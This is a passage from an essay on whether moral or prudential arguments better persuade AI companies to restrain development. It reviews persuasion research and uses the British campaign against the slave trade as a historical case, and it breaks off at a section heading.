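Antinyan and Asatryan offer two explanations for why threats work better than moral appeals. Taxpayers may care more about money than about morality, or tax authorities may be better at changing people's beliefs about audits than their beliefs about right and wrong. If the second explanation is correct, the result depends heavily on who sends the letter. A tax office's threat is credible because the office really does audit people, even though the letter doesn't change the chance of an audit. A campaign group can't audit an AI company. Where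 no law requires testing, the group can only warn of lawsuits, lost customers or future laws, which an executive may find easier to dismiss.

### How onlookers judge a leader's reasons

A company that decides to limit its AI work must explain the decision to its staff, its investors and the public. Van Zant and Moore (2015), in *Leaders' Use of Moral Justifications Increases Policy Support*, tested how people react to the reasons leaders give for their policies. In one experiment, volunteers read six proposals, half from public officials and half from business leaders. In one proposal, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *It's the right thing to do*, an official who wanted to fund a retirement-planning agency gave either a moral reason, that it would let retired people live in comfort and dignity, or a practical one, that it would keep them from draining public funds.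 Volunteers were more supportive of proposals when the reason was moral.

The same thing happened when 252 people read about a chief executive who planned to give employees free healthy meals. The Association for Psychological Science's *CEOs Perceived as Moral Rally More Support* reports that the plan was more popular when the executive said it was for employees' well-being than when the executive said it would get them to work longer hours and take fewer sick days. Readers also thought better of the executive who gave the moral reason, and Van Zant and Moore believe this is why the plan got more support. In another experiment, they described the executive to 251 people as either kind or cruel. People supported the kind executive's plan whichever reason the executive gave.

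In these experiments, unlike those on debts and taxes, the practical reasons offered benefits to the employer or public finances but none to the reader. The results show that onlookers prefer leaders who seem to care about others. This helps a company decide how to present its restraint, but it is weaker evidence about how to persuade the company to restrain itself.

A company may also gain little from moral language if people doubt its sincerity. Van Zant and Moore found that people's beliefs about a leader's private motives affected their support more than the leader's public position did. An AI company that called a delay a moral duty might get no credit for it if customers suspected that the product was simply not ready.

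In the last experiment, an executive promised employees a pay rise and then cancelled it because of unexpected economic difficulties. Readers were less outraged if the executive had originally called the rise fair than if the executive had called it a way to keep staff productive and stop them leaving. If safety pledges work the same way, a company will face less outrage for breaking a pledge it made in moral terms, which should worry anyone who relies on voluntary pledges.

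### Whether moral appeals backfire

Some campaigners avoid moral appeals for fear of a backlash, and two meta-analyses from 2026 seem to disagree about that risk. *Forced to Face the Truth* (Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 400 studies of moral reminders and finds an average effect of *g* = 0.24, but significant backfiring in 12 percent of studies. The University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact* (2026) reports that Sylvia Xu and colleagues found a small positive effect on behaviour and no condition in which the effect was negative.

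Both results can be right, because one describes individual studies and the other describes averages. Suppose ten studies test moral appeals with pushy wording, and the effect is 0.2 in eight of them and −0.3 in the other two. The appeals backfired in two studies, but their average effect is still 0.1. Someone who looked only at averages would find no condition in which moral appeals do harm.

The two teams also define moral appeals differently. Xu and colleagues studied persuasive messages that aim to invoke a moral obligation. Frohly and colleagues included information about the consequences of an act, statements about social norms, and cues that merely bring morality to mind. Some of the appeals that backfired may therefore be ones that Xu and colleagues would have left out.

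Some of the messages probably did make people behave worse, because 12 percent is well above the share of negative results that chance would produce. If moral reminders never had any effect, about 2.5 percent of studies would still find a significant negative one by luck at the usual significance threshold. If the true effect were always positive, the share would be even lower.

A message can also backfire with part of its audience. *When Moral Appeals Backfire and Discourage the Adoption of Plant-Based Meat Alternatives* (2026) reports that an appeal to animal welfare increased the intention to buy meat substitutes only among people who were not very attached to meat, and backfired among others. This is a problem for campaigners, because the people whose behaviour they most want to change are often the most attached to it. A message about limiting AI could seem safe when tested on the general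 public but still annoy AI developers.

Two results, roughly converted to the same scale, suggest that a campaigner who asks people to give up something valuable should also expect an effect much smaller than the average of 0.24. When 25 percent of people comply with a request, the standard deviation is about 43 percentage points, so an effect of 0.24 would raise compliance by about 10 points. The 1.4 points that the moral tax letters added to the effect of a reminder equal an effect of about 0.03. The moral text message in Indonesia had an effect of about 0.09.

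### What makes an appeal work better or worse

#### The audience's existing motives

Charities often reward donors but sometimes play the reward down, perhaps for fear of putting donors off. Yoon and Woolley (2024), in *The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether this is wise in three experiments with 2,203 adults and a fundraising campaign aimed at 22,468 university alumni. Making the reward more prominent worked better on people with little motivation to help others. It led people to think more about their own benefit, which mattered more to those who did not already care about the cause.

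In an earlier poster, Yoon (2021) measured this motivation by asking 381 Americans how far they agreed with statements such as "It is my moral responsibility to help out with the cause". Yoon also counted how many clicks they donated, and predicted that a more prominent reward would make no difference to highly motivated people, who would help anyway. If that is right, a campaigner who is unsure how much an audience cares should usually mention how the audience would benefit.

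The Alaskan results fit this pattern. In the 2019 working paper, the "Warm your heart" card raised the average gift by about 45 percent among people who had not donated the year before, and it had a smaller relative effect on previous donors. The tyre-check studies fit less well, since the students preferred the environmental appeal whether or not they had strong environmental values. But only 51 students took part, and they reported how they would feel, whereas Yoon and Woolley measured what a much larger sample of people did. The rewards in Yoon and Woolley's studies were also offered in addition to a good cause, while the money sign at the petrol station gave drivers no other reason to act.

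This suggests leading with the moral argument when writing to AI company executives who already worry about the public, and with the prudential one when writing to those who don't. The prudential argument works only if restraint really would benefit the company, as the donors in Yoon and Woolley's study could actually get the rewards they read about.

#### Norms and consequences

Xu and colleagues found that moral appeals work better when they mention what other people do (a descriptive norm), as in "most others recycle". Frohly and colleagues found that information about what people approve of or think others should do (an injunctive norm) was more likely to backfire. It may therefore be safer to tell a developer that other companies test their models than that everyone thinks it should test its own.

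The evidence for appealing to descriptive norms, or what most people do, is mixed. Letters telling taxpayers that most people pay on time did no better than other moral letters. The appeal also has to be true, and if most developers release models without independent tests, truthfully describing the norm will give the reader an excuse to do the same.

A message about what others do, which appeals to a descriptive norm, can also be a prudential argument. In an assurance game, where each developer wants to hold back only if the other does, learning that a rival tests its models makes testing more attractive even to a purely selfish company. If such a message worked, it would be hard to tell whether the company had followed the norm or acted out of self-interest.

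Frohly and colleagues found that information about consequences was particularly effective. An example is "An untested model could help someone shut down a hospital." This message also gives a selfish reader a reason for concern, since the company might have to pay for the damage.

#### Blame and pressure

Xu and colleagues found that appeals work better when they stress what is wrong with failing to comply instead of what is good about complying. "Releasing this model untested would put strangers in danger" should therefore persuade more people than "testing this model would keep strangers safe". The Indonesian text message took the first approach by calling non-payment an injustice.

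Negative messages may be less suitable for recruiting supporters. Kantorowicz (2026) describes an experiment with more than 31,000 Americans that compared 17 ways of encouraging people to campaign on climate change. Messages about positive emotions and what people can achieve together worked best. One possible reason for the difference is that a late payer has done something wrong and can put it right alone, while a citizen asked to write to a legislator has done nothing wrong and may doubt that one more letter will matter.

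Pushy wording weakened moral appeals in Xu and colleagues' analysis, probably because people dislike feeling that they are losing their freedom to choose. A message can make a strong moral claim without being pushy. The Indonesian message accused people of injustice but asked them to "please" pay at their earliest convenience. In a small follow-up survey, 80 percent of customers who had received a moral message said they would like to get it again, the same share as among those who had received the plain reminder. Polite wording may help less in a campaign to make testing compulsory, because the proposal itself would take away a company's choice.

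### From individuals to AI companies

Most of these studies tested requests that cost individuals little or nothing. Taking a coupon was free, and Alaskans could give as little as $25 from a dividend of $1,884. A company that delays a new AI model could lose a large part of its market. The studies of debts and taxes come closer to the company's situation, but the borrowers had agreed to repay and the taxpayers already owed the tax by law. It may be harder to persuade a company to accept a limit that it has never agreed to and that no law yet imposes.

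Competition between developers weakens the comparison further, because a developer that stops to test may fall behind one that carries on, while a borrower who repays a debt does not fall behind one who defaults.

Organisations may also respond differently from individuals because several people have to agree on a decision and justify it to one another. Some experiments have tested managers, but the only large body of evidence here on organisations comes from research on taxes. Antinyan and Asatryan found no robust difference in how individuals and businesses responded to letters. Only 65 of their 270 estimates came from samples of only businesses, and none of those businesses had to decide whether to give up a lead in a race.

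Small effects are also less useful when the audience is small. The moral message in Indonesia changed the behaviour of about one late customer in 23, which is useful to a bank that can text thousands of people at almost no cost. That effect is too small for a campaigner who needs to persuade all of the four or five leading AI developers. But a campaigner could meet the leaders of so few companies in person. Visits from tax officials raised compliance by 2.6 points more than letters did, although few trials used visits and the evidence for the difference is weak.

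## What each appeal does to later bargaining and compliance

An appeal that persuades people to accept limits on AI can still make it harder to negotiate a law or to keep companies complying with it.

### Moral messages and compromise

In *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* (2022), Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues looked for such side effects in three experiments on surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Every participant read a neutral description of one technology, and all but the control group also read either a moral or a cost argument against it. The moral arguments were that surveillance technology harms people or violates their liberty, and that hiring algorithms are harmful and biased. The cost arguments were that the technology is expensive and works badly.

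Participants then reported how strongly they supported the technology and answered two questions about their moral conviction, which is how much a person sees their attitude as a matter of fundamental right and wrong. The table gives effect sizes (*d*) compared with the control group. The first two rows cover all three experiments, and the last covers only the third.

| Outcome | Moral message | Cost message |
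|---|---|---|
| Opposition to the technology | +0.42 to +0.78 | +0.43 to +0.67 |
| Moral conviction | +0.16 to +0.55 | −0.10 to −0.20 |
| Willingness to compromise in a game | −0.16 | −0.06 (could be chance) |

The moral and cost messages were about equally persuasive, but the moral messages strengthened people's moral convictions while the cost messages weakened them, though the weakening in the first experiment just missed statistical significance. In the third experiment, the cost message made people's opinions more certain and more extreme, even as they came to see the issue as less of a moral one. The moral messages also made people angrier and more disgusted, which may be why their moral convictions grew stronger.

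The third experiment, which had 1,015 participants, ended with the compromise game. Each person learned that they would negotiate with someone who held the opposite view of hiring algorithms. Each had to choose one of six policies, ranging from full use of the algorithm to none, and they reached a deal only if they chose the same one. The policies gave the other person 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the payoff. No policy split the money evenly, so one person in any deal got 40 percent or less.

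People who had read the moral message offered their opponents less than the control group did, but the effect was small (0.16). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average reader of the moral message was less generous than about 56 percent of the control group. The cost message did not make people more willing to compromise than the control group, although Kodapanakkal and colleagues had expected it to. The difference between the moral and cost messages in the game was about 0.10, which could easily be chance in a study of this size. The game is therefore better evidence that moral messages hinder compromise than that cost messages help it.

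Questions about politicians and managers gave similar but less consistent results. Readers of the moral message were more likely than the others to support a mayoral candidate who would reject any concession on hiring algorithms, but about as likely as the others to support one who would make concessions. They were less willing than readers of the cost message to work with a manager who would compromise (*d* = 0.25).

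How much this matters depends on how much room there is for a deal, because stubbornness helps a negotiator only until the other side would rather have no deal. Suppose supporters of a testing law ask for 90 days of tests but would settle for 30, and the legislators whose votes they need will accept at most 45. If a moral campaign convinces the supporters that anything under 60 days would be a betrayal, no law will pass, even if the campaign has also made the idea more popular. If it raises their minimum only to 40 days, a law can still pass, and it will probably be stronger.

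### Existing moral opposition to AI

Some people hold moral convictions about AI before any campaigner reaches them. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found roughly as much moral language about AI as about vaccines and genetically modified organisms. They also surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI and found that between 6 and 44 percent were opposed outright, depending on the use.

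The researchers tested whether this opposition was moral by checking whether it depended on consequences. Most opponents said they would not change their minds even if AI proved beneficial. Most also thought that a little of the practice was as wrong as a lot, and that it was wrong everywhere. In an earlier version of the paper, most opponents of AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits in this way. People who objected morally to one use tended to object to others, but they usually gave practical reasons. A campaigner who answers each of those reasons may therefore not change their minds.

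These convictions also predicted behaviour. The researchers invited participants back 75 and 573 days later for a task in which using AI would help them. People used AI 42 percent less for each standard deviation higher they had scored on moralisation. This is a correlation, so some other trait could explain both the scores and the behaviour. The survey answers may also be unreliable, because someone asked to imagine that AI has proved beneficial may not accept the premise, and someone who says nothing would change their mind may be wrong.

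People who oppose AI on moral grounds might support a campaign to limit it and still be hard to satisfy with a testing law. If someone thinks AI companions are wrong in themselves, testing the companions for dangerous abilities would not address the objection. The surveys covered uses of AI, not the risks of developing more powerful systems, so they don't show how many people would refuse a compromise over testing.

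Refusing to weigh consequences can be reasonable. Kant's rule against false promises applies even when a lie would benefit the person telling it, and "do not endanger strangers without their consent" can be a rule of the same kind. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) grants that such a refusal could be reasonable for AI but questions whether it is. Two months earlier, in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, she complained that the people with the strongest objections were leaving the debate.

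Firm refusal can also keep a movement going. Kodapanakkal and colleagues cite research in which moral convictions increased political engagement and collective action. *Intrinsic Value Framing and Consensus Increase Commitment to Radical Action* (2026) links moral conviction to both conventional and radical action, and suggests that such conviction can come from valuing nature or animals for their own sake. A campaign that needs volunteers for years might therefore want the same convictions that would hinder it in negotiations. Citizens with no shares in an AI company and no seat on its board may also have little to bargain with except their refusal to cooperate.

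### Arguing from the audience's values

A moral argument may fail because the audience doesn't share the speaker's moral values. Moral reframing means arguing for a policy from the audience's moral values instead. Someone who supports a testing law out of concern for fairness might tell a patriotic audience that no company should be free to endanger the nation.

In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) found that moral arguments for protecting the environment in newspaper opinion pieces and video advertisements mostly appealed to values that American liberals stress, such as preventing harm. They then wrote a message about how pollution contaminates the environment, appealing to purity, a value that conservatives stress more. Conservatives who read it supported environmental laws more than those who read a message about harm or an unrelated one. In later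 work, which Kodapanakkal and colleagues describe, Feinberg and Willer made conservatives more favourable to same-sex marriage by calling same-sex couples "proud and patriotic Americans".

Other researchers have had less success. Wolsko and colleagues had reported in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (2016) that appeals to patriotism, authority and purity made conservatives more supportive of conservation. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer repeated that work in two studies for *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (2026) and found that appeals to conservative values did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. Troy, Eng and Skurka tested five moral frames on 715 Americans in *Green and good?* (2024) and found no evidence that matching the frame to a person's values helped. Kodapanakkal and colleagues predicted that people whose attitudes to surveillance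 rested on harm or liberty would respond best to the corresponding message, but found no such effect.

The largest test suggests that reframed messages can work, but not by matching the audience's values, as their inventors proposed. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), whose researchers included Feinberg, Willer and Wolsko, compared ten well-known messages in a sample of 13,544 Americans. The purity message raised concern about climate change the most, by about 2.5 percentage points. But the messages persuaded Democrats and Republicans to much the same degree, whereas reframing should work mainly on the group whose values it matches. No message increased donations to environmental causes.

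One possible explanation is that party is a poor guide to a person's values. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, asked people about their values instead of guessing. In three experiments with 3,455 participants, care and compassion was the top value for most liberals and most conservatives. Messages that matched a person's actual top value modestly increased concern about climate change and support for climate policies across the political spectrum. When the researchers assumed the wrong value, the message backfired among moderates and conservatives.

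An experiment on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to every adult, supports the same conclusion. Dolan (2026) reports in *The right message can shift support for universal basic income* that Changlip Kim, Soren Jordan and colleagues measured how much 2,024 Americans valued equality and traditional families. Participants then read a story about baseball or one of four articles about the policy. One article said the policy would give everyone an "equal shot", and another said it would help households return to living on a single income. Reactions depended more on people's values than on their party. Republicans who valued equality became more supportive of the policy when the article presented it as a way to achieve equality, but there were only a handful of them.

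A campaigner who can't find out what an audience values would therefore do better to talk about protecting people from harm than to guess that conservatives want to hear about purity or patriotism. A reframed message is still a moral message, so if it succeeds, it may make people less willing to compromise, as the moral messages about hiring algorithms did.

Some advocates dislike the technique. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, asked 249 American liberals whether they would use a message based on conservative values to win conservatives over to environmental protection. Those who were willing thought it would work, while those who objected worried about their integrity. An audience that discovers the speaker doesn't share the value may also stop trusting the rest of the message. A speaker can avoid this problem by choosing a value that both sides hold,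 and the results of Reinero and colleagues suggest that such a value often exists.

### When a material reason weakens a moral one

Prudential appeals also have side effects. One is crowding out, the weakening of a moral motive when someone offers a material reason for the same act. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described the best-known example in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents picked their children up late and kept the staff waiting. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels, about $3, for arriving at least ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres rose to about twice its earlier level and did not fall when they dropped the fine 12 weeks later.

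The usual explanation is that the fine turned an imposition on the staff into a service that parents could buy. Parents had hurried because they felt guilty, but once they could pay, they felt that they had settled the matter, and the guilt did not return when the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that does not involve morality. Parents might not have known what would happen if they kept coming late, and some may have feared that the centre would eventually turn their child away. They could infer from the $3 fine that nothing worse was likely. On this account, the parents were acting out of prudence both before and after the fine was introduced.

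Both explanations are reasons to avoid small penalties for AI companies. If skipping a test saves a company $50 million, a $5 million fine would leave skipping profitable and might also persuade managers that it was an acceptable choice with a known price.

The day-care study tested a fine rather than an argument. The petrol station signs are closer to a prudential argument, and drivers took no coupons when the sign mentioned money. But crowding out is far from universal. Warnings about credit records and tax penalties did better than moral messages, perhaps because the penalties were large enough to outweigh any loss of moral motivation.

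Prudential reasons can also make onlookers distrust the people who give them. In *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires* (2023), Oriane Georgeac and Aneeta Rattan studied how companies explain why they want a diverse workforce. Some companies make a "business case" that diversity improves performance, and others appeal to fairness. The researchers showed such statements to members of the groups they described, including gay and transgender professionals, women in science and technology, and Black students. Those who read the business case expected to feel less at home in the company than those who read the fairness case, and worried more that the company would see them as representatives of a group. Georgeac and Rattan suggested that companies might do best to give no justification.

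The people in these experiments were the policy's intended beneficiaries, and they disliked hearing that the company valued them for what they could add to its profits. The public might react similarly to an AI company that says it tests its models because accidents are expensive. Such a statement also leaves open what the company will do if accidents become cheap. The experiments measured job seekers' sense of belonging, not the public's trust in safety promises, so this is only an analogy. Still, a campaigner who persuades an executive with a prudential argument shouldn't assume that the executive can safely repeat it to the public.

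### How long restraint lasts

A rumour can end restraint that rests on a prudential argument. If Alder and Birch would each lose 600 in a catastrophe, Alder should hold back only while it thinks the chance that Birch will do the same is more than one in three. Suppose Alder's managers put the chance at 50 percent. If they then hear that Birch is secretly training a larger model and lower their estimate to 30 percent, they will start racing, even though the benefits and dangers of AI have not changed.

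Technical progress can have the same effect. A company that rejects a hiring algorithm because it is expensive and inaccurate has no reason to reject it once engineers make it cheap and accurate. Arguments against weapons have failed in the same way when the weapons improved. The readers of the cost messages would lose their reason for opposing the algorithms just as quickly, even though they were not paying for them. A campaigner who relies on a prudential argument should therefore ask which facts it depends on and how soon they might change. Because AI's costs and abilities change within months, campaigners may need to get the limit into law while the argument still holds.

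Experiments have hardly tested whether moral reasons last longer. Kodapanakkal and colleagues measured people's convictions immediately after they read the messages. Participants in the study of moral opposition to AI still acted on their convictions after 573 days, but those convictions had not come from an experimenter's message. A conviction produced by reading a message once could fade within a week.

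Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, tracked the effects of persuasion over several decisions made in one sitting. They recruited 1,283 people to play a game in groups of about five. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens, worth up to 50 cents in all, and chose how many to give towards preventing a flood. If a group of five gave at least 30 tokens, each player kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was an 80 percent chance that everyone in the group would lose everything for that round.

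This is an assurance game, like the middle case of the race between Alder and Birch, because giving is worthwhile only if the others also give. If all five players give 6 tokens, each keeps 4. A player who gives 5 instead leaves the group one token short and keeps only 1 on average. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps 2 on average, and no one can do better by giving alone, because even 10 tokens would be far too few.

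In some groups, players chatted with an AI assistant that encouraged them to give more. One version of the assistant tailored its arguments to each player's preferences for dividing money, which an earlier test had measured. It talked to cooperative players about duty, fairness and the people counting on them, and told individualistic players that giving was a sensible way to insure against losing their own earnings. Other groups either chatted with an assistant that encouraged them to give less or read a short message in favour of giving.

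| What players received | Rounds out of five in which the group met its target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.75 |
| A short message in favour of giving | 3.76 |
| A cooperative assistant | 4.29 |
| A cooperative assistant with tailored arguments | 4.20 |
| A selfish assistant | 2.54 |
| A selfish assistant with tailored arguments | 2.04 |

The cooperative assistants helped mostly in the first round. Their advantage over the control group then faded, even though players talked to the assistant again before every decision. The selfish assistants affected play throughout the game and lowered players' earnings. Players who received tailored selfish advice earned an average bonus of 49 cents, compared with 68 cents in the control group.

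Tailoring did not improve the cooperative assistant's results overall, but it seems to have mattered for some players. Individualistic players who received tailored arguments gave significantly more than those in the control group, while cooperative players gave about the same with or without a cooperative assistant. This fits Yoon and Woolley's finding that benefits to oneself matter most to people with little motivation to help others. The result doesn't show that a prudential argument works better on such people than a moral one, because the researchers did not randomly assign players of the same type to hear about either duty or their own earnings.

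The difference between cooperative and selfish persuasion may also be smaller than it looks. The selfish assistants typically asked players to give two or three tokens less, while the cooperative ones asked for about one token more. The control groups already met their target three times out of four, so the cooperative assistants had less room to raise the success rate than the selfish ones had to lower it. In an assurance game, the effect of selfish advice can also compound, because players whose group has missed its target have less reason to trust each other in the next round, and if they give less as a result, that trust falls further.

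## The British campaign against the slave trade

In 1787, Quakers and Anglicans in London formed a committee to end Britain's part in the Atlantic slave trade. Parliament banned the trade twenty years later, and Britain then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries from continuing it. The campaign's leaders used both moral and prudential arguments, so historians can follow how each kind fared over decades.

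The campaigners started with little support. In 1783 the House of Commons dismissed the first Quaker petition against the trade. The same year, a court heard a case about the *Zong*, a ship whose crew had thrown 133 enslaved Africans overboard to claim the insurance. Morgan (2010), in *Ending the Slave Trade*, recounts that the Lord Chief Justice said it was "the same as if horses had been thrown overboard".

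### Clarkson's prudential case

Thomas Clarkson, an Anglican clergyman, had already written an essay on the injustice of the trade. In 1788 he set out to show that it was also bad policy in *An Essay on the Impolicy of the African Slave Trade*. He dedicated the book to a Member of Parliament for Yorkshire, evidently his ally William Wilberforce, whose actions he described as "founded on principle". In the dedication he apologised for praising the MP without his permission, but not for arguing from interest. He hoped to prove that Providence had "made the scale to preponderate in favour of humanity", meaning that doing right would also be advantageous.

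He thought the moral case needed this help because governments would not act on it alone. He wrote that nations "are guided by motives, that are termed political", and that if Britain gave up the trade, it would probably be because the trade was impolitic. Defenders of the trade also made claims about Britain's interests that a purely moral essay would not have answered.

One such claim was that the trade was a "nursery" for seamen, because it trained sailors whom the navy could use in wartime. Clarkson replied that it was a grave. He had collected crew lists, which showed that 88 slave ships returning to Liverpool had lost 631 of their 3,082 men. He then compared slave ships from Bristol with other British ships, adjusting for the size of the crews and the length of the voyages:

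| Trade | Deaths among 910 seamen in a year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade | more than 200 |
| East Indies | 37 |
| West Indies | 21 |
| St Petersburg | 10 |
| Newfoundland | 10 |
| Greenland | 9 |

To check whether Africa's climate killed sailors whatever their ships carried, Clarkson looked at ten ships that had gone to the African coast for wood. They lost 20 of their 164 men, or about 12 percent, while slave ships from the same port lost nearly a quarter, even though the wood ships had stayed on the coast longer. Ten ships are a small sample, but they were the right ones to compare with the slave ships.

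This argument was prudential for a government worried about its navy. But Clarkson also described captains beating sailors to death, and a reader with no interest in the navy could read those pages as a moral appeal on behalf of British seamen.

Clarkson's claims about African commerce were weaker. He argued that the slave trade crowded out a more valuable trade in Africa's natural products, but much of his evidence came from samples and chance finds. Someone had offered sixty guineas a ton for a red dyewood after testing half of one small log. A man building a hut had discovered a brilliant yellow dye when juice from a tree stained his shirt, but he had since died and nobody knew how to find the tree. Clarkson nevertheless predicted that Africa could supply spices for a fifth of what Britain paid the Dutch, and that £57 would buy as much cotton from Africa as £100 bought from Brazil.

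Clarkson told the owners of Caribbean plantations that abolition would make them richer, because they would no longer go into debt to buy people and would take better care of those they already held. The enslaved population of one Jamaican estate had grown from 233 in 1754 to 314 in 1786 without any new arrivals from Africa. Other planters did not do the same, Clarkson argued, partly because estate managers kept their jobs by producing a lot of sugar each year, not by keeping the workers alive. The managers' interests differed from the owners', just as an AI executive's can differ from the company's.

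Clarkson also had to address conditional restraint. Defenders of the trade said that if Britain stopped, France would take over its share. He doubted this, partly because France had its own abolition society, but he added that if France did take over, it would be taking on a trade that killed the sailors who worked in it. In terms of the race between Alder and Birch, he was claiming that restraint was Britain's dominant choice.

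He used the American War of Independence as a test. The number of British slave ships sailing each year fell from 175 in 1772 to 28 in 1779, but annual dock duties at Liverpool, the main slaving port, rose from £4,552 to £4,957 between those years. This was good evidence that the port could survive without the trade for a few years, though other wartime business may have helped.

### Petitions and defeats

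The wider public mostly heard about the horrors of the trade. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), report that more than 60,000 people probably signed petitions against it in 1788. In 1791 and 1792 about 390,000 did so, equivalent to almost a fifth of Britain's adult men. In 1789, a group of 769 Sheffield cutlers told Parliament that they wanted abolition even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. Clarkson had promised that everyone would gain, but the cutlers evidently supported abolition without believing him.

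Many people gave up West Indian sugar after the Commons rejected abolition in 1791. Clarkson later put their number at 300,000. They acted for a moral reason, but their boycott gave merchants and planters a prudential reason to worry about public opinion.

Abolitionists used both prudential and moral arguments in Parliament from the start. In a 1789 speech, which Basile describes in *Ending the “Inhuman Traffic”*, Wilberforce told MPs that slave ships made up less than a tenth of the tonnage leaving Liverpool. In 1792 the Commons voted to abolish the trade gradually, but the House of Lords did not agree.

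War with France began the next year. The French Revolution and a huge slave revolt in the French colony of St Domingue, now Haiti, made any reform look dangerous, and the campaign lost momentum for a decade. Public support could do little to revive it, since more people had signed the petitions of 1792 than had elected Parliament. A bill passed the Commons by 69 votes to 36 in 1804 but failed in the Lords, and the Commons rejected another in 1805, according to Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning*.

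### The Acts of 1806 and 1807

The war eventually gave abolitionists a prudential argument that Parliament accepted. James Stephen, a maritime lawyer and Wilberforce's brother-in-law, saw that they could present a partial ban as a way to hurt the enemy. British ships were carrying enslaved people to foreign colonies, including those of France and its allies, where plantations competed with Britain's. An MP who didn't care about the enslaved people could still vote for the ban to weaken Britain's rivals.

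The Foreign Slave Trade Act became law in May 1806. According to its full title, as catalogued by Royal Museums Greenwich, the act barred British subjects from taking slaves to foreign colonies, strengthened an order against most slave imports into colonies Britain had captured during the war, and stopped foreign slave ships from fitting out in British ports.

Clarkson had made much the same argument in 1788. He calculated that whenever British ships delivered enough people to add 900 workers to French or Spanish plantations, those countries gained 25 seamen and Britain lost 60. But Britain was then at peace with France, and the argument became more persuasive once that changed.

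Discovering Bristol estimates that the 1806 Act would destroy between two-thirds and three-quarters of the British slave trade, and adds that few of the trade's supporters in Parliament seemed to realise this. The estimate is more reliable as a measure of how much trade the Act made illegal than of how much it stopped. Some ships could have switched to Britain's older colonies or sailed illegally, and Parliament banned the rest of the trade within a year, before anyone could see the full effect of the first ban.

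A modern equivalent might be a ban on selling advanced computer chips to a rival country. People who want to slow AI everywhere could support it alongside people who only want their own country to win, but the second group might not want to go further. The abolitionists faced the same difficulty in 1807. The war had given Parliament a reason to stop British traders from supplying the enemy's plantations, but the remaining trade mostly supplied Britain's own.

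The abolitionists had some momentum. In July 1806 the British Parliament's *An act to prohibit for two years* kept new ships from joining the trade. Early in 1807 Wilberforce restated the whole case for abolition in *A Letter on the Abolition of the Slave Trade*. He addressed the 350-page book to his constituents in Yorkshire, but according to the Open University's *Wilberforce and slavery*, its real audience was the MPs and peers about to vote.

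Wilberforce said his main concern was the trade's effect on Africa, which he called a sum of "guilt and misery" without equal in history. But he opened by warning Britain that God punished nations for their crimes, that the war was going badly, and that it was time to "lighten the vessel of the state" of its guilt. Stephen, who had supplied the strategic argument the year before, now also wrote that the sources of God's wrath lay in Africa and the West Indies.

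Fear of divine punishment is both a moral and a prudential reason, because it appeals to Britain's safety but can persuade only people who already accept that the trade is wrong. Appeals to reputation can be classified by asking whether they would still apply if the act stayed secret, but that question doesn't help here because no act is secret from God. Wilberforce also wrote about commerce, the navy, foreign rivals and the danger of slave revolts. Historians who say that abolitionists won in 1807 by arguing from justice are therefore describing only the arguments that abolitionists emphasised.

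Santin (2014), in *From Moral Condemnation to Economic Strategies*, doubts that moral argument was enough. Santin classified the arguments abolitionist MPs made in debates between 1789 and 1807, and concluded that a law passed once they deliberately included more economic ones. The study is a useful check on the abolitionists' own accounts, but it covers few votes, and the government had also changed. Both Acts passed during the only year and a half between 1784 and 1830 when the Tories, the more conservative of the two main parties, were out of government. Abolitionists may also have made more economic arguments because they saw MPs becoming receptive to them.

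### Whether Britain gave up anything valuable

If the slave trade was already failing, Parliament's decision to abolish it is weak evidence that moral arguments can overcome self-interest. Lowell Ragatz, in *The Fall of the Planter Class in the British Caribbean* (1928), and Eric Williams, in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), argued that the sugar colonies were in decline by the time of abolition, with exhausted soil, rising costs and falling sugar prices. On this view, abolition cost little, and humanitarian language made an economic decision look noble.

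Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the West Indian economy was growing when Parliament abolished the slave trade. The figures mostly support him. According to Kaufmann and Pape, British ships carried 52 percent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. Morgan accepts that planters suffered during and after the American Revolution but finds that they recovered, and that the trade and the colonies had never been worth more to Britain than when Parliament ended the trade. UK Parliament's *What happened next* adds that the slave traders' stubborn defence of their business suggests it was still profitable.

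*Rational Dissent, Enlightenment, and Abolition of the British Slave Trade* (Page, 2011) describes David Ryden's 2009 attempt to revive Williams's argument. Ryden argued that a glut of sugar in the early 1800s led to abolition. Drescher answered that if there was a glut in the winter of 1807, Napoleon had caused it. A temporary glut could help explain why MPs voted for abolition that year, but it would not show that they were giving up a dying trade.

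Even if the slave trade was profitable, some of its opponents may have had selfish motives. Morgan points out that planters in long-settled islands such as Barbados needed new workers less, because the enslaved population in some places had begun to grow without imports. A ban would raise the price of the people they already held and hold back newer colonies such as Demerara. In 1801 a Barbadian estate manager said he would as soon advise throwing money into the sea as buying Africans. Some planters also thought that ending the trade would make slavery easier to defend. Clarkson's prudential case could persuade such planters to oppose the trade, but it gave them no reason to help him free enslaved people.

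### Sixty years of costs

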